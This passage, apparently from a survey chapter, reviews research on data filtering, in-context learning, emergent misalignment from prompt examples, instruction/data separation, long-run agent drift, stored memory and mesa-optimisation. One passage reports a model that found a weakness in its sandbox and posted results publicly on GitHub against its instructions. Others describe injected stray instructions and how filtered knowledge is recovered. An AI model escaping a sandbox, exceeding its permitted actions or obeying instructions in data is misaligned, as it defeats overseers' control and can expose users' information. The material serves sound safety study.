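The context is the least obvious case. With the weights fixed, the model's map from contexts to predictions stays the same, but the first part of a context can change how the model learns from the rest. For a learner trained on coins whose biases are drawn from Beta(1,1), one head raises the predicted probability of heads from 0.50 to 0.67. After 50 heads and 50 tails, another head raises it only from 0.500 to 0.505. For the current run only, those 100 flips make the learner respond almost exactly as if it had been trained on coins drawn from Beta(50,50) and had seen no flips.

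The parts also interact, so no experiment can assign a fixed share of a system's learning ability to each. Bursty sequences improved in-context learning in Chan and colleagues' transformers but not in their LSTMs. The effect of training data can also depend on the later training method. In one of Baines and colleagues' experiments, charter documents increased charter-following by 34% over a control when the later training used worked examples, but by only 8% when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Gibson and colleagues found that identical training setups can produce different inner learners by chance, so researchers need several runs of each version.

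Different claims depend on different versions of the distinction between learner and data. The claim that a developer followed a stated training procedure requires only a separation between the outer learner and the training set, and an inspector can check the code and the data independently. The claim that a deployed model has not changed since its last test requires a boundary at the end of training. Comparing the model's current weights with those it had when tested can settle this claim, but a model with identical weights may still behave differently in a new context.

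A claim about what a model will learn from a data set usually assumes a stronger separation between learner and data, in which the data's effect doesn't depend on what the model learned before. Implicit meta-learning is evidence against that assumption, so the claim has to specify the model and its training history as well as the data. Predictions based on inductive bias also have to specify which learner's bias they mean. The outer learner's bias affects which weights training is likely to produce, while the inner learner's bias affects what the trained model infers from its context.

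## Controlling a model by controlling what it is trained on

Many developers remove some dangerous material from a training set before training, which is called data filtering. The case for relying on it can be set out as two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's capabilities come from the content of its training data.
2. If a developer removes the content behind a capability, the model will not have that capability.
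3. Developers can therefore control what a model can do by selecting its training data.

The second premise requires that filtering leave a gap in what the model knows when training ends, and that the gap last. Unlike a printed encyclopedia, a language model can take in new content later, either from its context or through further training. Experiments suggest that filtering does leave gaps and that further training fills them slowly, but that a model can fill them at once from its context.

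### A model trained without part of biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on the full data set and the others on filtered versions. Training was otherwise the same, so differences between the models should come from the data. They filtered the data to remove the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark covering biology that is related to biological weapons but not dangerous in itself.

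The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which another language model had extracted from papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents passed at this stage. A small classifier could then judge the flagged documents. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the main training set and 9.4% of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. The "weak" filter did the same to the main set but used the classifier on the smaller one. This removed 5.0% of the smaller set, and the group filled the space with flagged documents that the classifier had approved. Even the version of the filter that used the most computation added less than 1% to the total.

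The term list tended to remove too much. On one test set, it flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were not relevant.

Many WMDP-Bio questions are easy to guess, which made the models' knowledge harder to measure. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%. The group therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which they never show the model the options together and instead compare the probability it gives to each. Random guessing would score 25% in both formats. The table shows the results, along with scores on four tests of general ability.

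| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

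The filtered models' general ability hardly changed. They did about as well as guessing when each answer option was scored separately, but well above chance when they were shown the options, so they had either kept some relevant knowledge or found other clues to the answers.

A filtered model might also score badly because the filter had removed exam-style questions about biology, leaving it with less practice. To check, the group trained two of the models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions. The unfiltered model's score rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the weakly filtered model's from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap between them barely changed, which suggests that the filtered model really had learned less biology.

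### Training on the removed subject afterwards

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on 24,453 papers about the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. O'Brien reports in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the filtered models improved but remained well below the unfiltered baseline. Safeguards that the group added after training were more than ten times less durable than the filtering. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text undid those safeguards but did not restore any of the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

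A summary of the work, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, calls this resistance to tampering, not robustness. EleutherAI, which led the project, does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited good data on the subject. The paper also concedes that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms. It argues that the data would be harder to get, since the WMDP data sets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make and truly dangerous material would take more expertise to produce.

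This is good evidence for the first premise when the capability consists of precise facts, but it is less convincing for tendencies, such as writing insults or going along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that these models were not consistently more resistant to later training than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works better for precise facts because these come from a small number of documents that a filter can find, whereas tendencies can emerge without precise knowledge. Their own experiments covered only one subject and used fairly weak models and multiple-choice questions.

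### The same facts in the context

To compare stored knowledge with knowledge from the context, the group had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions about 1,000 abstracts from the papers on the removed subject. The closed-book test gave a model only the question, while the open-book test also included the abstract, which contained the answer.

According to EleutherAI, the filtered model scored close to chance on the closed-book test and close to the unfiltered model on the open-book test. So filtering removed the model's knowledge of the facts but not its ability to use them.

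Even with the abstract in the context, the filtered model did slightly worse than the unfiltered one. EleutherAI suggests that models may perform best when they combine stored knowledge with what is in the context. It describes the test as equivalent to using a search tool that always finds the right passage and never returns anything misleading, which real search tools cannot match.

The open-book test is easier than it may seem. Claude was instructed to write questions that experts could answer without the abstract and that anyone could answer easily with it, so a model mainly needs to find the relevant sentence. That is closer to what a retrieval head does than to learning an unfamiliar skill. The result shows that the filtered models could read about the removed subject, but not whether they could have become competent in it from a long context. A model with a 2,048-token context is poorly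 suited to testing that.

O'Brien and colleagues could block this use of context with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's activations when it processes text on a chosen subject. Filtered models with circuit breaking did badly even when the text they were given contained the answer. In the experiments described earlier, the unlearning method RMU had a similar but unwanted side effect. But circuit breaking is much less durable than filtering, and no combination of the two succeeded in every test.

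### Filtering single tokens

Perhaps the filter was too crude. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from short quotations in English documents. A filter that works on whole documents must either let fragments like these through or throw away a lot of harmless text with them.

The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. A classifier with 224 million weights marked individual tokens as medical or not, so it could mark "insert the catheter" and leave the rest of a paragraph alone. They treated the marked tokens in one of two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder replaces each marked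 token, so the model never reads it.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and compared both methods with a filter that removes whole documents. They measured success by how much training computation the filtering in effect wasted. On medical text, the largest model trained with token removal predicted only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. These figures are estimates from the trend in the unfiltered models' losses, but the difference between them is very large. Token removal and document filtering both became more effective as the models grew.

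Measuring loss on medical text favors filtering, because filtering works by changing that loss. The researchers therefore tested the largest models on two sets of medical exam questions too, and all the filtered models scored near chance. Answers to ordinary health questions also got much worse, and token filtering lowered the correctness score by a factor of ten or more. Some answers were fluent but false, and others repeated the same word over and over. Performance on other subjects was about the same as without filtering, apart from a slight drop in biology.

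Filtering was also harder to undo than unlearning, though only slightly in the case of document filtering. The researchers trained the models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to reach that level as one that had gone through unlearning with RMU. A model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many.

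When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering clearly less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but the resulting models do worse at everything.

Token filtering strengthens the claim that a model can finish training without a capability, but does little to show that the model won't acquire it later. Filtering also may not keep getting more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from a few examples in its context. Their largest model was far smaller than current ones, and the experiments with altered labels suggest that larger models learn more from a prompt.

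### Tigers and zebras

Even perfectly filtering the training data might not be enough to control a model. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google DeepMind, makes this argument about unlearning. Exact unlearning, the ideal case, produces a model indistinguishable from one retrained without the unwanted material. No unlearning method can remove more than that, so any problem that remains after exact unlearning also applies to perfect filtering.

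Their example is a model with six basic pieces of knowledge: ears, eyes, tail, big, striped and gallops. It combines them into three concepts:

- A cat has ears, eyes and a tail.
- A tiger is a cat that is big and striped.
- A zebra is big and striped, and gallops.

Suppose the developer wants a model that cannot reason about tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model still has the concept of a cat, and it still needs "big" and "striped" to reason about zebras. If a user describes a big striped cat, the model has the concepts it needs to reason about tigers again. The developer could also remove "big" and "striped", but then the model could no longer reason properly about zebras.

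Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". If M is the original model, M′ is the model after unlearning and x is a question about the removed subject, the claim is that some prompt makes the two behave alike:

M′(prompt, x) ≈ M(x)

The paper contains no experiment, so it does not show how long such a prompt would have to be or how closely the two models would agree. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that models cannot solve every task perfectly from a description.

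The example works so well because a tiger, as the paper defines it, is nothing more than its parts. Much specialist knowledge can't be worked out from a definition, such as the boiling point of a particular compound or the result of a particular experiment. If a filter has removed such a fact, someone has to give the model the fact itself, as happened with the abstracts in the open-book test. Many practical skills probably lie in between, with some steps that follow from general science and some details that don't. A developer may find it hard to tell in advance which is which, and the paper similarly notes that it is not always obvious what a model can infer from harmless knowledge.

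In the Bayesian account, an ideal learner can never infer a task that had zero probability under its training data. But removing every document about tigers doesn't necessarily set the probability of "tiger" to zero, because a model that can combine familiar concepts may still give some probability to a big striped cat. Filtering makes that combination less likely before the model reads the prompt, but a clear description in the prompt can make up for this.

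Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to check a model's inputs and outputs. They add that these checks also have limits, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

### What filtering still achieves

Defenders of filtering can reply that whoever puts the missing content into the context must already have it. O'Brien and colleagues make this point about search tools, arguing that if a model can find a dangerous document with one, a person could do the same without the model, so the model adds little. Their open-book test illustrates this, because the questions were meant to be easy for any reader who had the abstract.

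The reply is weaker when a person has a technical paper but can't understand it, or doesn't know which of a thousand papers to look for. A model that explains the paper or picks out the right one has added something, even though all the content came from outside the model. The reply is also weaker for agents, which can search for documents themselves, so the user may never have had the content.

A context is also small compared with a training set. The papers on the removed subject came to roughly 150 million tokens, since two passes through them made about 300 million. A context of a million tokens would hold less than 1% of that. A good search tool helps when the answer is in one passage, but less when a task needs background from an entire field. Even with much shorter documents, the best models solved fewer than 30% of the tasks in CL-bench, though strict marking explains part of the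 low score.

Filtering can make misuse harder, but not impossible. It costs the developer little, its effect survives ordinary fine-tuning, and restoring the knowledge to the weights requires good data on the subject. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the stored knowledge would have to do more of its reasoning about the subject in writing, which would give monitoring systems more to inspect. That seems plausible, but it only helps if the developer can see the model's output, which they can't once other people run the model on their own computers.

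For a model that stays on the developer's servers, the ability to learn from context can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving sensitive biology out of the weights and giving trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, access to a database that the model can read. The developer would then control the capability by controlling the context. This is sensible, but it differs from the safeguard in the original argument, which relied only on selecting the training data.

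### Whether filtering also changes how a model learns

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Filtering training data is an attempt to specify some of what a model learns. But training data also shapes how a model learns from its context, so removing content may change that too.

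Using a list of technical terms to filter out papers could slightly weaken the pressure on a model to learn from context. In small networks, in-context learning depends on features of the data such as rare items, clusters of repeated items and the number of different tasks. Technical papers have the first two features, because they repeat rare terms many times within a few pages. The filter could also make no difference, since papers on physics, law and computing have the same features and stay in the training set. This is an inference from experiments on artificial data, which don't show how large the effect would be for a filter that removes a few per cent of ordinary text.

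Loss masking raises a more specific concern, because the choice of which tokens to mask can change which learning procedures a network acquires. The HAPAX method ignored the loss on tokens a model could copy, and the resulting model was much worse at copying. A medical filter chooses tokens by subject, not by whether the model could copy them, so its effect on copying should be much smaller. But technical terms often recur within a document, and masking them removes some of the training signal for learning to track them.

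The results in *Deep Ignorance* are reassuring but limited. The filtered models did no worse than the unfiltered one on LAMBADA, which requires a model to use a whole passage to predict its last word. The weakly filtered model scored seven percentage points higher, but much of that difference may be noise, since another evaluation of the unfiltered model gave 51.9% instead of 47.1%. The open-book test also found only a small gap. That gap could exist because the filtered model lacks useful background knowledge or because it became slightly worse at reading biology, and the test can't separate the two. Neither test measures how quickly a model learns a new task from examples.

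Rathi and Radford measured a change in how filtered models learn from later training, rather than from context. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents distinguished the two kinds poorly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. All the models had the same refusal training, so the difference came from their earlier training data.

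The researchers' explanation is that a model trained with token removal can easily tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, and learns to refuse when it sees unfamiliar ones. As with implicit meta-learning, it is open to question whether this is a new way of learning or ordinary generalisation. Either way, models whose data had been filtered for the same subject by two different methods responded very differently to the same further training.

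A failed experiment by O'Brien and colleagues also suggests that documents do more than supply facts. They had Claude rewrite the biology papers with false information and mixed the altered papers into the last stage of a filtered model's training. They hoped to weaken the model's knowledge of the removed subject further, but its scores on that subject often went up. The false papers can't have taught it the right answers, so the group suspects that the papers made the model familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

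A direct test would give filtered and unfiltered models the same new tasks, with the same examples in the prompt, and compare how much each example helps. The tasks would need to come from both inside and outside the removed subject, and have answers that neither model could have learned in training. The models from *Deep Ignorance* would suit this test well, since they are public and differ only in their data.

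If filtering the training data made a model slightly worse at learning from context, the model would be a little less useful, but also a little safer than the list of removed documents suggests. If filtering instead made the model rely more on its context, as training on less memorable data did in some small networks, the model would be better at recovering the removed knowledge from context.

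## Testing a model whose weights are fixed but whose behaviour can still change

Filtering cannot determine what a model will do, so developers also test the finished model before they release it. The usual argument for relying on these tests is that the weights stay the same after training, so people will use the same model that evaluators tested, and the test results describe how it will behave.

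The weak step is the last one. Fixed weights fix a map from histories to actions:

π<sub>θ</sub>(a | h)

This is the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a after history h, its context so far. The mapping from histories to action probabilities stays the same after release, but the histories vary. The three coin learners gave different predictions only after they had seen some flips, so a test with an empty history would not have distinguished them.

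### How quickly histories multiply

If an agent's tools can respond to each action in ten different ways, there are 10<sup>n</sup> possible histories of n steps. A million test runs could cover every five-step history ten times, but at most one in 10<sup>14</sup> of the twenty-step histories.

This count exaggerates the difficulty, since many histories differ in ways that don't matter. An ideal coin predictor ignores the order of the flips, so an evaluator who knew this could cover all 20-flip histories by testing 21 sequences, one for each number of heads. Tests of language models similarly assume that the untested histories are enough like the tested ones. This assumption is hard to check, because nobody has a list of the features of a history that affect a language model's behaviour.

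Evaluators can also miss failures that follow rare histories. Suppose one kind of history leads to bad behaviour and occurs once in 100,000 runs. An evaluator who samples 10,000 realistic runs has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, while ten million runs after release would include about a hundred cases. Running more tests would help, but a failure that only appears after 200 steps will never show up in a 50-step test.

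### Bad conduct from eight examples

In emergent misalignment, narrow examples of bad behaviour change how a model behaves on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning models on insecure code, and Afonin and colleagues later produced it with examples in the prompt alone. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the effect depends on how the examples appear in the context.

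Each of their prompts contained eight pieces of harmful advice, about either risky investments or extreme sports, followed by a question from a set of 64. In the "demonstration" version, the advice appeared as an assistant's answers to users, and the prompt ended with a space for the next answer. In the "document" version, the same answers appeared word for word as excerpts to consult, without the users' questions. The group used ten separate sets of eight examples for each topic, which gave 640 answers per topic and version. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

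With the financial advice, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time after demonstrations and 0.6% of the time after documents. With the sports advice, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. For example, after demonstrations, the model answered a question about loneliness after a move abroad by recommending cutting off all contact with friends and family back home. After reading the same advice as documents, it suggested learning a few phrases of the local language.

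The result seems solid for this model. All ten sets showed a gap for both topics, although its size ranged from 11 to 44 points. The rates were almost the same on the 35 questions unrelated to money or physical risk as on all 64. Two people also rated 320 answers without knowing which version had produced each one, and they found nearly the same difference as the judge.

The group then varied the format further, using one set of financial advice and 128 answers for each format.

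| How the eight answers appeared | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| Demonstrations, with a space for the next answer | 37.5% |
| The log, with a request to continue in the same way | 52.3% |
| The documents, with the same request | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout therefore had almost no effect by itself. Asking the model to continue also had no effect when the advice was sound, since every rate with safe documents was zero. The model's behaviour changed only when the context both contained harmful behaviour and prompted the model to continue it.

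The demonstrations were part of a single message. When Liu and colleagues instead put the bad answers into a real conversation history as the assistant's earlier turns, the rate stayed between 0% and 4.8% unless they also asked the model to continue the pattern. With that request, the rate rose to around 50% in Gemini and was similar whether the answers came from the assistant or from a tool. In xAI's Grok 4.1, the request raised the rate to 35% for financial advice from the assistant but only to 1% for the same advice from a tool.

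Other models were less susceptible. Grok's gap between demonstrations and documents was 10.9 points for financial advice. Kimi K2.5 had a small gap for false beliefs and almost none for financial advice. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap, but their tests had only 32 answers per condition, and a model that fails nearly 10% of the time could still produce no failures in 32 answers.

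Examples in the context can change a model's general conduct, not just its answers on the topic of the examples. In a related experiment, the group asked Gemini the questions without examples and found no misaligned answers in 256 tries. An evaluator who ran only that test would have missed the misaligned behaviour. Evaluators also can't assume that the longest context will produce the most misaligned answers. With a single set of financial examples, the rate of misaligned answers was about 40% after two to eight demonstrations and about 8% after 64, as the model refused more often.

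The other lesson is that models partly distinguish between text to treat as evidence and behaviour to continue. Training on ordinary text should favour an inner learner that does this, because a speaker's earlier answers predict their next answer much better than a quoted document does. Liu and colleagues do not claim to have found the mechanism, and they note that ordinary instruction-following would predict much of the same pattern. They also used the distinction as a safeguard. In each of four comparisons, a system message telling Gemini to treat the material as untrusted evidence reduced misaligned answers from 40–56% to none in 105 tries. They did not test prompts optimised to defeat the message, so this is stronger evidence of the message's effect than of its security.

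Misalignment from fine-tuning may spread differently from misalignment from a prompt. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that fine-tuned models behaved worst on questions whose internal representations were close to those of the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad conduct. Models prompted to adopt an evil persona showed no such trend. They did not test prompts with examples like those in the Gemini experiment, but their result suggests that questions that detect one kind of misalignment may not detect the other.

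### Whether models separate instructions from data

Evaluators would have fewer histories to worry about if models never obeyed instructions in the documents they read. Documents would still affect the answers, as they should, but they could not give the model a new task. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure this. They describe a model as a function g(s, d), where s is the instruction, d is the data and the output is a probability distribution over texts. They then add a stray instruction x, called a probe, to one or the other:

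separation = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

D measures how different the two output distributions are, and E is the average over many examples. A model that just joins its two inputs would score zero, because it would give the same output wherever the probe was.

In practice, the group used probes with one-word answers. For example, the instruction asks for the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the paragraph ends by asking what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe instead of only analysing it. The practical score is based on the probes the model answers when they are part of the instruction, and is the share of those it does not answer when they are part of the data. If it answers 80 probes in the instruction and still answers 60 of those in the data, the score is 20/80, or 25%.

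The nine models in the study, all from 2024 or earlier, scored between 13% and 73%, and the more capable models in a family tended to do worse. Clearer prompts raised GPT-4's score from 21% to 95%, though GPT-4 had helped generate the test. Fine-tuning the other models that the group could train raised their average score from 37.5% to 95.5%, but lowered the share of probes that they answered as instructions from 67.8% to 50.0%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they somewhat overstate the problem because the group placed the data in the user's message, which models learn to obey.

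More recent models still have difficulty ignoring stray instructions. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, tested models on documents containing harmless leftovers from ordinary work, such as an editor's note to revise a paragraph. A model passed only if it did the user's task correctly and ignored all three stray notes. Among Qwen3 models that answered without reasoning first, the pass rate fell from 66% for the smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, to 38% for the largest, with 235 billion. Reasoning improved the largest models' results but worsened those of many smaller models. Leading commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro generally did better, but none was fully robust.

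Su and colleagues attribute the decline to larger models inferring too much from the text. This fits the label experiments, in which larger models also learned more readily from their prompts. The same ability that helps a model pick up a task from a user's slight hints is harmful when the hints come from an old editor's note. Additional reinforcement learning improved robustness by up to 15.5%, apparently without making the models worse at following instructions in general, so the problem doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of scale.

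Other researchers try to mark the boundary between instructions and data more firmly. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes training models on text in which each instruction and each piece of data has its own labelled block. The model should carry out an instruction only when an explicit call names it. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes building the separation into the architecture. Even a perfect separation would leave some histories to test, because a false statement in a document can mislead a model without instructing it.

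### Long runs and stored memory

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, the software that builds prompts, calls tools and manages state. It also describes a growing role for learning while a model is in use. Testing only the model therefore leaves out part of what a developer deploys.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some of its staff access to a model trained to work alone for very long periods, then paused access because the model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. In one case, the model was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the barrier meant to isolate it, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub,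 as the benchmark's own instructions asked. Earlier models had given up on that step.

This case involves both long runs and the separation of instructions from data, since the model followed instructions in its task material over those it had received directly. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. This is the account's most direct evidence that behaviour changes as the context grows. The other failures may have come more from persistence than from anything the model learned during the run. OpenAI gives no failure rates.

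OpenAI's remedies included new tests based on the failures and a monitor that reviews a whole run instead of single actions. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user. Steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a result that nobody would approve, so a test or monitor that checks steps one at a time can miss the problem.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured a milder change over long runs. They collected records of 57 real coding sessions and copied the context at several points in each. They asked the model an unrelated question in each copy, then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the rest of the session. In a fresh chat, a model might deny having a favourite programming language, but after hours of coding work it might name Python. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the model's usual manner as an assistant,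 and the group compared these scores with those after meaningless filler text of the same length.

On one session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models moved away from their usual manner by at least 0.3 points. The change was often present at the first measurement and did not grow steadily. Compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of the context with a summary, did not reliably undo it. The size of the change depended on the judge, and across all 57 sessions judges disagreed even about its average direction. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 changed by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly changed at all. The study measures manner rather than safety, but the early onset is encouraging because evaluators may be able to detect such changes with fairly short histories.

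Stored memory carries what happens in one session into the next. If m<sub>t</sub> is the agent's memory at the start of session t and h<sub>t</sub> is everything that happens in that session, the harness and the model together carry out an update

m<sub>t+1</sub> = W(m<sub>t</sub>, h<sub>t</sub>)

and the model reads m<sub>t+1</sub> at the start of the next session. This has the same form as a training step, θ<sub>new</sub> = U(θ, d), except that the result goes into a file instead of the weights. An agent with memory can therefore keep learning for months while its weights stay fixed, and an evaluator who tests it with an empty memory has tested only its first day. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, found that what an agent stores in one session can steer a later one, even after 100 unrelated sessions in between, though they had used prompts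 to make the first agent misaligned.

Such changes can also be gradual. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent with long-term memory can drift from its intended behaviour without doing anything unusual at any single step. It cites simulations by Lam and colleagues in which behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, but treats this number as a rough estimate because real experience may be much more or less varied than simulated experience.

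### Resetting and replaying a fixed model

Defenders of the testing argument can reply that fixed weights still make a model much easier to test. An evaluator can save a history, return to any point in it and run the model again. If a run goes wrong at step 500, the evaluator can remove one document from step 40 and see whether the failure still occurs. The snapshots in *ContextEcho* are a working example. Every copy of a fixed model also maps histories to actions in the same way, so a fault that one user finds is evidence about all the other copies.

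A model that updates its weights in use, as some newer architectures do, loses part of this advantage. After a month of serving different customers, two copies have different weights, and the tests run before release don't apply exactly to either. A developer could save and test the weights after every update, but that requires much more storage and testing. Finding the cause of a behaviour is also harder. Deleting a document from a saved context is quick, but removing its effect from the weights requires repeating the later updates without it or using unlearning, which can do other damage.

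The reply is right about what fixed weights make possible, but a long run is harder to replay than a conversation. OpenAI tested its new monitor by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. But the model did not always try the same thing again, partly because its outputs are random and partly because OpenAI could not reconstruct the environments perfectly. A saved context contains what a website returned at the time, but not what it would have returned if the model had acted differently.

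Recorded histories also contain the choices of the model that produced them. In the comparison of 23 models, Ding and colleagues gave every model the same transcript of a session with Claude, so most were continuing another model's work. They note that they have not tested how all 23 would change over sessions of their own. A developer who tests a new model on an old model's logs has the same difficulty, because the new model may never get into the situations in the logs and may get into others that the old one never reached. The developer can find out which situations the new model gets into only by running it for a long time, and a test of a week's work may take close to a week.

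A test result is easier to interpret when the evaluator states which histories the test covered. If an evaluator samples 3,000 realistic runs of up to 200 steps, each starting from an empty memory, and finds no failures, the failure rate for runs of that kind is probably below 0.1%. The result doesn't set a comparable limit on the failure rate for runs of 2,000 steps, or for an agent that starts each day by reading a year of its own notes.

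## Predicting a model's goals from its training process

Evaluators can test only a small share of the histories an agent might encounter, so some safety researchers try to predict a trained model's goals from how developers trained it. A reliable prediction would be very useful, because a model that pursues a goal will also pursue it in situations nobody has tested. Their arguments mostly reason from the outer learner, which people choose and understand fairly well. But a trained model also learns from its context, and conclusions about the outer learner may not apply to this inner learner.

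### Optimisers inside trained models

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argues that training can produce a model with its own objective. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. Gradient descent fits this definition because it searches through possible weights for ones with a low loss. If it finds weights that make the network run such a search itself, the network is a mesa-optimiser. The base objective is the loss or reward that training uses to choose between networks, and the mesa-objective is the criterion that the network uses to choose between outputs.

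The definition depends on what happens inside a system, so good results alone don't make something an optimiser. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer searched for a way to do that.

Developers choose the base objective, but training selects networks only by what they do on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. Two objectives would earn it the same reward:

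- O<sub>base</sub> = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise
- O<sub>alt</sub> = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise

If the agent learned to reach red objects rather than doors, it might skilfully navigate a new maze to a red object and ignore the blue doors. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls such an agent pseudo-aligned, and calls the task of making the mesa-objective match the base objective the inner alignment problem.

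Their main reason to expect mesa-optimisers is the diversity of training tasks. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training can supply P bits of optimisation in total, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Building a network that does x bits of optimisation for itself costs f(x) of these, and training has to spread the rest over all N situations. Each situation therefore gets

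(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. If P is 1,000 and f(x) is x² (a choice made only for illustration), the total is highest when x is N/2. With 2 situations, the network should do 1 bit of its own optimisation and leave about 500 to training. With 60, it should do 30 bits itself, and training adds fewer than 2. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

Later experiments found something similar in small networks, which memorised their tasks when trained on few and acquired a learning procedure when trained on many. But those networks learned to count states or fit a line, which is much simpler than planning. The experiments support the claim that diverse training shifts work from the training process to the trained network, but they don't show that the network does this work by searching for ways to reach a goal.

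Recent works mostly restate the theoretical case that training can produce mesa-optimisers. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that mesa-optimisation is likely in capable systems because a search procedure is more compact than a lookup table and some tasks require planning. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says that a mesa-optimiser can appear whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including one that predicts the next word.

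### Whether in-context learning qualifies

Von Oswald and colleagues applied the term to transformers in 2023, mainly to stress that training had produced the mechanism they found. Zheng and colleagues also call their trained transformer a mesa-optimiser, although it performs only one step of gradient descent. In both cases the mesa-objective is known to be the squared error of a temporary model Φ on the earlier part of the sequence.

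This is a borderline case under the 2019 definition. The attention layer computes a step that would reduce the error, but it never computes the error itself, and one step from a fixed starting point is hardly a search. Deeper networks can come closer to meeting the definition. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that, with suitable weights, a stack of linear attention layers approaches the minimum of the error plus a penalty on large values of Φ, getting closer with each added layer.

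More important for safety, the objective measures error only on items already in the context, so the network can reduce that error only by changing Φ. Making later items easier to predict would not help, because the sum does not include them. Minimising the error, however well, only improves the fit to past items. If the error is a poor guide to the next item, the network will predict badly, which is very different from an agent that competently walks to the wrong object.

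The networks in the in-context regression experiments saw only sequences of numbers, while a language model has to predict people. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behaviour may require something like human judgement, including motives for choosing one thing over another, and that a model could reuse this machinery to optimise for itself. This worry is reasonable, but the regression experiments provide no evidence for it.

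Designers can also build an inner objective into the network. Von Oswald and colleagues designed an attention layer, the mesa-layer, that finds the exact Φ with the lowest penalised error in one layer instead of approaching it over many. As in test-time training, the designer chooses the form of the objective, but training still sets the keys and values.

### Agents that learn from reward

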